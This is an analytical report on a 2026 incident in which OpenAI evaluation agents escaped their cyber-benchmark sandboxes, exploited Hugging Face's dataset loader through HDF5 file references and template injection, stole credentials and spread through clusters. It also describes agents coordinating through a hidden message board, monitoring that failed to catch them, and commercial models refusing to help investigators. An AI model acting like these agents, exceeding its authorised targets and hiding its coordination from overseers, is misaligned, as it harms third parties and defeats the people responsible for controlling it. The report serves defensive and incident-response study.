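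HDF5 is a format for large scientific datasets. Its external raw storage feature lets an HDF5 file describe an array and give the location of a separate file that holds the array's numbers. Heber (2026), who directs the organisation that maintains the format, explains that the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files that gave the locations of files on Hugging Face's own server. The worker opened those files and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. OpenAI adds that the contents came back through the interface that supplies a dataset's first rows.

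As noze notes, the allowlist covered only remote addresses, so the loader did not check paths to files on the worker's own disk. It should have refused any path outside the uploaded dataset.

The agents obtained the worker program's source code and its environment variables, which included secrets and access tokens for production systems. The tokens were immediately useful, and agents in other evaluations reused one of them. The source code may have helped with the next flaw, since it would have shown how the loader handled each part of a configuration.

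None of the agents' code had run on the worker yet. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls the flaw a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. The HDF5 library has no special rights, but the worker that used it could read files containing secrets.

The external storage feature has existed since HDF5 1.0.0 and worked as documented, so Hugging Face had to fix its own software. That conclusion suits the organisation behind the format, but Heber also accepts that "working as designed" is not a sufficient answer. He argues that HDF5 needs separate rules for untrusted files, so that software reading them would refuse access to outside files by default.

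OpenAI describes another HDF5 flaw that the agents used the same day. A worker read past the end of a block of memory and returned a limited amount of the data that followed. Because this was a parsing error, refusing references to other files would probably not have prevented it. Even a program that only parses files therefore needs isolation.

#### A template where the loader expected a number

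The agents used another part of the same loader to run code. Some datasets come with a descriptor that lists, for each piece of data, the file that contains it, the position where it starts and its length. A large dataset can have thousands of pieces with nearly identical addresses, so the descriptor can use templates, in which a short placeholder stands for the repeated text.

The loader filled in these templates with Jinja2, a Python library that evaluates expressions inside templates. Without restrictions, such an expression can run Python code. Jinja2 has a restricted mode for templates from untrusted sources, but the loader didn't use it when evaluating the agents' expression. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the agents put the expression in a field that should have contained a numeric position. The loader could have stopped the attack by accepting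 only numbers there.

One agent confirmed that it could use the flaw to run a command but did not run one. Soon after the memory disclosure, an agent used the flaw to run a command on a worker. OpenAI considers this the first known case of its agents running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

Later that day an agent used the flaw to install a small control program on workers, and that evening results began arriving from more of them. OpenAI eventually counted 41 production dataset workers where its agents had run code. Agents running the internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, but a GPT-5.6 agent also repeated the template attack on a different worker. The agents obtained credentials from the workers and used them to enter the rest of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

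#### Two accounts of the first flaw

Hugging Face's first public notice and its later technical timeline both include a template injection, but they differ on the other path into its systems. In the notice of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the break-in to "two code-execution paths": the template injection and a "remote-code dataset loader", which normally means a loader that runs Python code supplied with a dataset. In the timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes at length, Hugging Face instead says that the first path was the HDF5 feature that returned local files.

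The later version is more convincing because OpenAI reconstructed the same events and also found that the agents read files before they ran any commands. Hugging Face's open-source library for loading datasets had also dropped support for loader scripts in 2025, although the notice doesn't include the version the workers used.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed, and that Hugging Face expressed the right level of certainty in its first notice. This is fair for the effect on customers, which Hugging Face said it was still assessing. But it expressed no similar doubt in the notice about how the attacker got in.

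The difference matters to other companies with similar pipelines. An engineer who relied on the first notice might have disabled remote code and restricted templates but still accepted HDF5 files that referred to local paths, which would have left their workers' secrets exposed. Articles by Chizhik and SC Media, both written before the timeline appeared, also describe two ways to execute code.

### A pipeline designed for hostile files

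A safer pipeline starts by limiting what an uploaded file can make its reader do.

| Upload | What its author may be able to cause | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | The reader runs code | Use safetensors, or store the file without loading it |
| Safetensors weights | Nothing beyond supplying numbers, unless the reader has a flaw | Check that the listed sizes and positions fit the file |
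| Loader script | The reader runs any code in the script | Refuse to run it by default |
| HDF5 file | The reader opens other files | Reject outside references unless a dataset needs them |
| Descriptor with templates | The reader evaluates expressions | Treat template text as plain text |

The HDF Group recommends detecting references from HDF5 files to other files without following them. If a dataset needs these references, it recommends allowing only approved locations. It advises similar controls for other HDF5 features that can open files or load plugins. SecureLayer7, the security firm that published Hatagale's article, recommends disabling template evaluation and external references, preferring safe formats, and parsing files in a sandbox.

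These rules cover only anticipated risks. The memory disclosure did not depend on a feature that an operator could turn off, and the next flaw may be in a format considered safe. The rest of the design should therefore assume that an uploaded file can take over the program that reads it.

#### One sandbox for each job

A disposable sandbox processes one dataset and is then deleted, so if a malicious file takes it over, the sandbox contains no other user's data and the file cannot affect the next job. The control program that the agents installed in July checked for new commands every five seconds. A disposable sandbox with a time limit would have stopped that program when the job ended.

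The extra start time should be small. Firecracker's 125 milliseconds would add just over 1 percent to a ten-second job. It would add 25 percent to a half-second preview, but a platform can start empty sandboxes in advance and discard each one after use.

#### Keeping secrets out of the parser

Environment variables are a convenient way to give a program its passwords. But as Hatagale points out, the program passes them to every process it starts, and on Linux they can also be read as a file, which is how the HDF5 flaw exposed them.

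The difficulty is that the pipeline needs some credentials, for example to open private datasets and save its results. An operator can deal with this by dividing the work among three programs:

- A downloader uses a short-lived token for one dataset, copies the necessary files into a new sandbox and keeps the token to itself.
- A parser in that sandbox reads the files without any credentials.
- A publisher outside the sandbox checks that the result is a table of ordinary values within a set size, then saves it.

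The HDF5 flaw could then have exposed only the uploaded dataset and the sandbox's own software. The parser's source code would still be readable, so it must not contain passwords.

The downloader and publisher hold the credentials, so they should be small programs that never interpret the dataset's contents. Otherwise an attacker could target them instead.

#### What blocking the network can and cannot do

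Security writers disagree about how much network controls would have helped. Hatagale recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and says the loader's own allowlist was too easy to bypass. Forkast, a news site, warns that network controls "will not save you" when the flaw is in how a program processes local data.

Forkast is right about the HDF5 flaw. The agents received the worker's files through the dataset preview, which exists to send data to users. Blocking the worker's other connections would not have stopped this, so the secrets had to be kept where the worker could not read them.

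The warning is too strong for the template flaw. The agents used that flaw to download their control program, which then needed a network connection to receive commands and return results. Without one, the agents could still have run code, but would have had to submit a new dataset for each set of commands and get any results through the preview.

Workers must have no network access during parsing, not even to the platform itself. According to OpenAI, the control program exchanged commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face. A rule that let workers contact only Hugging Face would have allowed this traffic. The parser doesn't need that connection if a separate program downloads everything first.

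### What Hugging Face repaired and what it reported as untouched

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in its dataset loader. Forkast reports that the company also blocked workers' access to the metadata service, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch. An internal service that had used one credential for several clusters now has a separate one for each. The notice of 16 July also lists stricter admission controls, which determine which workloads a cluster will accept.

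Fixing the two flaws protects only against those flaws, while the metadata block and the separate credentials should limit what code can reach even if someone finds another way to run it on a worker. In its technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found.

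Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and reported that its published packages and container images were clean. According to noze, Hugging Face checked them against their expected digests (hashes). This is good evidence, provided that the intruder could not also alter the expected values.

The customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets connected with cybersecurity benchmarks. Published extracts of the timeline differ slightly about this connection. According to the extract in skybrian-links, the datasets contained solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same research group. According to the one Schneier quotes, the names and files only suggest such a connection. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server.

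"Untouched" here refers to what Hugging Face publishes, because the agents did gain the ability to change some of its private source code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly says that an attacker may have had write access even if there is no unauthorised package. OpenAI says its agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change the code, which triggered an automated test. The proposal was never merged or released. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account unless the review counted only changes that remained.

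Hugging Face's findings about what the agents read are harder to check than its findings about published files, because reading a file doesn't change its digest. They depend instead on how complete the logs are. noze reports that network records rule out bulk extraction from the dataset server's database, but it had found no independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's findings about what was read when it summarised the timeline.

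## Credentials and the spread from one foothold

OpenAI's agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face dataset worker at 16:07 UTC on 11 July 2026. In under 13 hours, they used credentials they found along the way to gain administrative access in several of Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI describes no new software flaw in that period. SANS Internet Storm Center also says that once the attacker could run code, the intrusion spread mostly through exposed service credentials.

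### The credentials within a workload's reach

Most credentials in cloud systems are bearer credentials, meaning the service accepts them from anyone who has a copy. A program running on a cluster can usually find several kinds of credentials.

Credentials in environment variables, which the HDF5 flaw exposed at Hugging Face, are the easiest to find. Getting credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service also requires a network request. The service issues them for the role that the operator gave the machine, without identifying which program on the machine sent the request. Unless something blocks the request, code that takes over one process can get the same rights as the machine's management software.

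Kubernetes gives programs their own identities, called service accounts. By default, it places a token for the pod's service account in a file inside the pod. What a thief can do with the token depends on the permissions the operator has given the account. If the account has none, the token is nearly harmless, but if it can read secrets or create pods, the token may be enough to take over the cluster.

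Passwords for databases and outside services usually sit in a secrets manager or in Kubernetes Secret objects. A workload needs a credential to read them, so one credential can expose many others. Kubernetes also grants access to a whole Secret rather than to individual keys in it. Docker's *17,600 Actions* mentions a production secret at Hugging Face that contained 136 keys, and a program permitted to read one could have read them all.

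### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token

An attacker who steals a token can act as one account, with that account's rights, until the token expires or the operator revokes it. If the attacker steals the key that a server uses to sign its tokens, they can forge tokens for any account, with any rights and any expiry date. Revoking a forged token achieves little because the attacker can make another, so the operator has to replace the key. This also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

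OpenAI and Hugging Face both lost signing keys in July. When agents running a different model found Artifactory's stolen key on 19 July, it was six days old and still worked, because OpenAI did not yet know that anyone had taken it. OpenAI notes that the agents could make new administrator tokens at any time, so they did not need to keep a program running on the server. At Hugging Face, agents used production signing material to forge a token that opened a 731 MB private file in a user's account, without needing the user to leak anything.

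An operator can keep the signing key in a separate service or hardware device that signs tokens without revealing the key. An attacker who controls the server can then request signatures during the break-in but cannot copy the key. Code running on the Artifactory server could read its key, so the agents could copy it.

### Credentials the agents had before the break-in

The first credential in the campaign was a shared one that many of OpenAI's sandboxes used for the package proxy. Agents used it to exchange notes in May and as the starting point for their attack on the proxy's token-refresh function in June.

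The 14 Hugging Face user tokens of 10 July came from a public dataset on Hugging Face. Before sharing the tokens, the agent that found them confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. An agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, and other agents had found six on 26 May. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those were among the 14. Agents got the login for the outside account where they stored their false image and Ruby package from a public archive of pasted text.

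The agents may not have needed the 14 tokens. Almost anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset, so an agent could perhaps have uploaded the malicious files from a new account. The tokens let it skip registration and attach the uploads to real users. Signing up would not have given the agents the credentials they took next.

### From one worker to several clusters

The agents' access from a worker depended on which credential they tried. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained the temporary credentials that the metadata service issues to the machine. These let it read information about that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

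Agents running the internal research model got further. One used Kubernetes' interfaces for issuing tokens and managing containers to enter a container with host-level privileges, which gave it root access to the machine. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a stored secret, the kind of request that Kubernetes had denied the GPT-5.6 agent. At least one worker was therefore running a program whose identity had too much access, even though the workers' machine identity was sensibly limited.

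The secret belonged to a connector for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The agent used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gain what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. Since an administrator can also make changes, the phrase probably means that the agent had an administrator's rights but used them only to see what the cluster contained.

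Early on 12 July, an agent created a privileged pod in a separate cluster that ran sandboxes. The pod had access to the host's network, processes and files, so whoever controlled it effectively controlled the machine. Another agent created a pod in a second connected cluster.

The two companies describe the extent of the spread differently. OpenAI's summary lists one cluster with administrator-equivalent access and another with the privileged pod. Hugging Face wrote in its notice of 16 July that the intruder had moved into several internal clusters. These statements are compatible, because an intruder can enter a cluster without becoming its administrator. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI describes administrative and host-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

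#### Two controls with their keys in one kind of store

The secrets stored in the clusters gave access to systems outside Kubernetes. The agents took production database passwords, three types of token for the company's messaging platform, a cloud service-account key and dozens of keys for outside services. They also found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories and a key for its virtual private network (VPN), which lets an outside machine join the company's internal network.

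Hugging Face protected its repositories with both a login and network restrictions, so an attacker needed both a repository key and a VPN key. But both keys were in Kubernetes secrets, and an attacker who could read those secrets could defeat both controls. Late on 12 July the agents enrolled their machine on Modal in the VPN. Within two hours they were downloading source code, and they eventually took four private repositories.

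The agents extracted the VPN key nearly 27 hours before they used it, and found the repository key about an hour before that. Replacing either key during that time would have interrupted the theft, but Hugging Face would also have had to remove the agents from its workers, because they could have collected the replacement there.

Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud provider was a dry run. A dry run simulates an action without performing it, and can reveal whether the credential would have permitted it. The lack of damage is therefore weak evidence that the stolen credentials had limited rights.

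### The 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud

OpenAI's own infrastructure had the same weakness. On 19 July, agents took tokens for its continuous-integration (CI) system from a compromised worker's file system. They then used cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets in OpenAI's secrets-management service, including keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

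In OpenAI's table of events, this happened at 14:43 UTC, 76 minutes before agents used the Linux kernel flaw to become root on the host. If the times are right, patching the kernel would have protected the host but not those secrets, because agents could already access the credentials that opened the secrets service.

Later that day the agents became administrators of OpenAI's cloud Kubernetes service. They created a privileged pod and, after one failed attempt, used a second to attach a copy of a machine's disk. Such a copy can contain any credential that a program has saved to a file.

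OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. The 956 figure counts entries in a store, not systems the agents entered, so it overstates the damage they had done by that evening. It is a better measure of the repair work, because an operator has to treat every secret an intruder has read as stolen.

### Losing a key without an escape

Some sandbox products place credentials inside the sandbox, where the code can read them. Daytona, which sells cloud sandboxes, describes one case in its *Security Advisory* (2026). When a customer logged in to a sandbox with Daytona's tools, a process inside the sandbox held the customer's credential in memory. The default sandbox also let any user become root without a password, so anyone with a command shell there could read the credential and impersonate the customer. Sandboxes that customers had built without root access were not affected. Daytona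 fixed the flaw on 9 April, the day it received the report.

A safer design keeps the real key in a proxy outside the sandbox. The code sends its request without the key, and the proxy adds it on the way to the service. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, works this way, but a flaw in it could expose keys without anyone breaking out of a microVM.

The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, concerned third-party kits, add-ons that configure an agent. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the internet domains that could receive the developer's key. According to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker checked on later runs only that the developer had approved the service and did not recheck the destination. If an update to the kit named an attacker's server, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer.

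PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. The faulty code handled keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats a credential with no approved destination as missing.

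The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation, but a theft would be hard to recognise in Docker's logs. According to IT之家, the logs showed that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key. Developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version should therefore replace their keys even if the logs look normal.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two earlier credential flaws in the same product, both from 8 October. In one, the proxy failed to hide login tokens from the sandbox if the provider's hostname had different capitalisation from the version it expected. In the other, untrusted code could add a login of its own to a request, which might send the developer's data to an attacker's account. Both flaws came from incomplete checks on requests that the proxy was supposed to control.

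Even with these flaws, the design is no worse than putting keys in the sandbox, where code can read them directly. But a proxy has to check the destination every time it adds a key, and even a perfect proxy only prevents theft. While the sandbox is running, its code can still send requests through the proxy, which adds the key. If the key can delete a repository, the code may be able to delete it without having the key.

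### Which defence would have cut which step

The table compares the main defences with the events of July. The last column is as important as the middle one because each defence would have left the agents another way to proceed.

| Defence | Step it would have cut | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each run, with its own storage | Agents sharing notes through the common proxy credential | Access that needs no login |
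| Short-lived tokens with narrow rights | Later use of leaked and stolen tokens | Theft of fresh tokens from a machine the attacker still controls |
| Secrets added by a proxy outside the sandbox | Workers revealing production credentials through the dataset preview | Misuse of the key through the proxy |
| Blocked metadata service | Agents collecting machine credentials from workers | Credentials stored elsewhere on the machine |
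| Minimal cluster permissions | A worker's account reading the connector secret | Whatever the worker needs for its job |
| Scanning for leaked tokens | Agents using the 14 Hugging Face tokens | Leaks that an attacker finds first |

#### Separate identities

Giving each run its own proxy credential isolates the runs from each other only if each credential also has its own permissions. If 1,000 runs had 1,000 different credentials but could all write to the same folder, they could still exchange notes. The separate credentials would, however, let the operator see which run wrote each note and cut off only that run.

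Separate credentials would probably not have stopped the June takeover of the proxy. The flaw was exploitable with an ordinary valid credential, so a run's own credential might have worked as well as a shared one. Separate credentials probably would not have stopped the second message board either, which agents set up after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads.

#### Short lifetimes

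On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed its environment. If the credentials had expired an hour after disclosure, agents in other evaluations would have had 34 minutes to use them. This would have prevented much, but not all, of the later reuse. Shorter lifetimes would have helped less once agents were running code on the workers, because the agents could collect each new credential as it arrived.

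Narrow rights limit what an attacker who is still inside can reach. If a token can read only one dataset, renewing it does not give access to any others. Operators can also limit where a credential works. If Hugging Face's VPN had accepted only machines the company had registered, the agents could not have used the key alone to enrol a computer on Modal.

#### Cluster permissions

Minimal permissions would probably have limited the July intrusion more than any other defence in the table. A worker that turns uploaded files into a preview has no obvious need to read an access-management connector's secret. Without that permission, the agents would still have controlled 41 workers and the credentials in them, but they would have needed another way to reach the connector.

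The refusals that the GPT-5.6 agent met show that such limits work in practice, but the limits have to cover every identity on the machine because an attacker can try each one. Operators should check the programs' service accounts as well as the machine's role, remove the automatic token from pods that never contact Kubernetes, and split large secrets so that each program can read only its own keys. They should also reject privileged pods by default and make sure that no account a workload can use is able to change that rule.

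#### Finding leaks before attackers do

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how quickly attackers find leaked keys. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that they published 300 container images on eight public registries over four months. Each image contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers did not advertise any of them.

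In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys after a median of 51 seconds. They had tried 93 percent of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. A scanner that searches public files once a day would find a leaked key too late, so a platform should check each upload before it becomes public. If a key gets out, the owner has to revoke it, because deleting the file is not enough.

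The attackers sometimes waited before exploiting a key. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, but the heaviest use came about a month after the last upload, when someone emptied an account in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that the bots' operators sell working keys to buyers who use them later. A key that expired after a week would have stopped working before the heaviest use.

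In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. This is evidence that narrow permissions protect against thieves who want free computing. It is weaker evidence about attackers with a particular target, such as the agents of July 2026. A key to a single dataset could have been useful to them if that dataset contained the answers.

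In an earlier incident, disclosed in May 2024, someone might have accessed some of the secrets that users kept in Hugging Face Spaces. Hugging Face revoked its own tokens among those secrets. It then made tokens with selectable permissions the default, removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations and said it had improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens.

Two years later, a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform contained 14 working tokens with write access, and Hugging Face was better placed than anyone to look for them. OpenAI does not say what kind of tokens they were or how long they had been there, so it is unclear whether the reforms missed them or the scanning was too slow. Either way, the platform that issued a token can cancel it without waiting for the owner to notice the leak.

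## How the activity was noticed and stopped

Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. In the eight weeks before that, OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the activity four times.

### The warnings OpenAI received

The table lists the signals and the decisions that followed. In most cases the staff did not know what the last column shows.

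| Date (2026) | What OpenAI saw | What it concluded or did | What agents could already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No response reported | Reach the internet through two services |
| 27 June | A port sweep in the research network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue | Administer the package proxy |
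| 5 July | A failed proxy and a monitoring alert | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the proxy | Run commands on the proxy |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Cyber evaluations resumed | Find another way out, which took them less than two days |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Sign their own administrator tokens for the proxy |
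| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | Responders stopped the evaluation later that day | The same |

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one internal team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still weren't aware of the message board in early July.

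The second of the four warnings may have been the most valuable, because closing the message board and the route to the internet in May might have kept the main model of the July attack from practising with them in training.

The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries the numbered connection points on many machines to find which services respond. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package proxy to exchange messages and move through the network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on-call staff nevertheless decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They seem to have missed the two administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before the alert, since OpenAI first mentions an unauthorised account among the discoveries of 5 July.

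OpenAI has not explained that decision. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, so an explanation may still emerge. The staff had reason to take the alert seriously, because in May METR had published a review of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents included sandbox escapes, and that OpenAI was one of four companies that had given METR access to their most capable internal models.

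The outage was the first signal that led to a repair. Responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and scripts that could run commands on the proxy. Before rebuilding the server, they took it offline and preserved its storage. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI locked the proxy down without understanding the full scale of the activity.

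The people in charge evidently didn't know what the 27 June responders had learned about the message board. They saw the problem as a compromised server with a known flaw, so resuming the evaluations on 7 July seemed reasonable once that server had been replaced. Anyone who knew that agents in separate evaluations were passing techniques to one another would have considered it a poor decision.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an autonomous attacker working from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about its own data, a detail that Willison marks with an exclamation point in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The notice could have prompted OpenAI to search its own logs instead, as it had found evaluation agents in control of its proxy less than two weeks earlier.

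OpenAI connected its incident to the break-in at Hugging Face almost by chance. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package proxy in its evidence.

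### Why a cyber evaluation hides a real attack

Security monitoring looks for actions that are rare in ordinary work, such as scanning ports, running exploit code or gaining root access. In a cyber evaluation, these actions are part of the assigned task, so the alerts they trigger are routine. Staff who see hundreds of these alerts learn to dismiss them.

The size of the effect depends on how many honest agents trigger the same alarm. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, and a rule that detects exploit code flagged all 1,200 board users and half of the others. It would flag 10,600 agents, about one in nine of which had used the board.

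Suppose a different rule flags contact with any system other than the agent's own target. If it flagged all of the 1,200 agents that used the board and 1 percent of the others, 86 percent of the flagged agents would have used the board. The alarm rates are invented, but the comparison shows why an evaluation needs rules about which systems an agent contacts as well as what it does.

Such a rule does not cover agents that act through a permitted service, so the operator also has to watch the package proxy's outgoing connections. An alert on the proxy's 8 July connection to a bug tracker would have been hard to mistake for normal testing.

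Better rules would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders had already identified the agents and what they were doing. Knowing that the traffic came from an authorised evaluation may have reassured them. But OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack only their assigned targets, not the surrounding research network.

Elastic, which sells monitoring software, lists signs that distinguish an AI agent from a human intruder. Agents repeat commands that have already worked, follow a skilled step with a malformed one, and mention benchmark tasks in their searches. These signs are useful to a company like Hugging Face, where no such agent should be running, but of little use inside OpenAI's sandboxes, where every workload is an agent working on a benchmark. Elastic's other advice, which applies in both places, is to set alerts for outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials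 or contacting an unfamiliar destination, even if an approved tool started the program.

### How Hugging Face caught and reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts. The company says that no single alert exposed the intrusion, and that its system revealed it by connecting several. This is a sensible way to look for an attacker whose individual actions appear minor, but the only evidence that it worked comes from the company that built it.

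The activity was not stopped especially quickly. The last action in the recovered record is from 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 46 hours after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that somebody could have seen the July signals sooner.

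Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had done. It grouped the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into some 6,280 clusters, according to its timeline as Schneier quotes it. At one minute each, a person would need 293 hours to read all the actions, or 105 hours to read the clusters. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log instead. These agents rebuilt the order of events, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

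Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company.

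Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center similarly warns against assuming that incident-response tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face's advice suits its business of hosting open models, but it is still sound. A provider could fix the refusals by giving verified investigators a less restricted service, but the investigators would still have to send another company a file full of live passwords.

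AI analysts can be swayed by the reasoning of the agents they study. According to The Indian Express, this happened often during METR's outside investigation at OpenAI, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called his team's AI analysts "very credulous". Hugging Face's reconstruction is probably less exposed to this problem because it was built from the agents' recorded actions, not their explanations of them. It also agrees with OpenAI's separate reconstruction on the main steps.

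### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had originally agreed on two days but worked at OpenAI's offices for six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI invited them back first to clear up questions about the data, and then to give them more complete data.

Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 complete records of individual agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning. From these, they counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. The count is approximate because there was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from the data.

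#### What lay outside the team's scope

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues read date from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and the company's investigation and repair plans. So nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how its staff handled the warnings in May, June and July. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and their task didn't include confirming its claims.

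OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the team's report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

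The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated these terms and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. It quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, who wants mandatory reporting of containment failures. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the result "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days and the reliance on AI analysis.

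The investigators would probably agree, since most of the evidence for that judgment comes from their own report. Shortly before the investigation, according to The Decoder, METR said that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that outside researchers should be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. The six-day investigation fell well short of that standard. The limits on scope did more harm than the short timeframe, though, because they excluded the questions where OpenAI had most reason to want a favourable answer.

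### Stopping the agents

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and activity on the message board then declined. The remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code before the company shut them out.

On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud and became root on a machine in its cluster. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

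Those secrets included sensor credentials. OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with its monitoring, but it now advises organisations to assume that models may attack security controls. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the monitoring system's credentials separately, where no research workload can reach them.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed what the agents had built. They terminated six pods, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its cloud Kubernetes service, database and storage. In its early July repair, OpenAI had rebuilt only the proxy. By the end of 20 July, it had blocked ExploitGym from running.

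Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had stopped every workload using the family of models behind most of the attack. Two days later the company halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint, a copy saved during training, that was still handling a little traffic. OpenAI then moved the affected checkpoints from their original locations to restricted storage.

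### New monitoring and the 30-minute rule

In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI aims to detect problems and respond to them faster. The plan starts with the same minimum level of monitoring for all research environments, covering identities, network traffic and changes to the systems that manage the clusters. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host machines to detect workloads that gain extra privileges.

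Some of the new alarms are tripwires, decoys that no legitimate task needs. A typical one is a fake password that alerts the security team when anyone tries it. Tripwires suit cyber evaluations because an agent can attack its assigned target without setting one off. Programs that OpenAI calls automated probers will regularly test whether the controls still work.

The largest addition is monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI already had such monitors but had concentrated them on employees' use of its coding agents rather than on research workloads. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

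A monitor that finds something concerning should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and they can then end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

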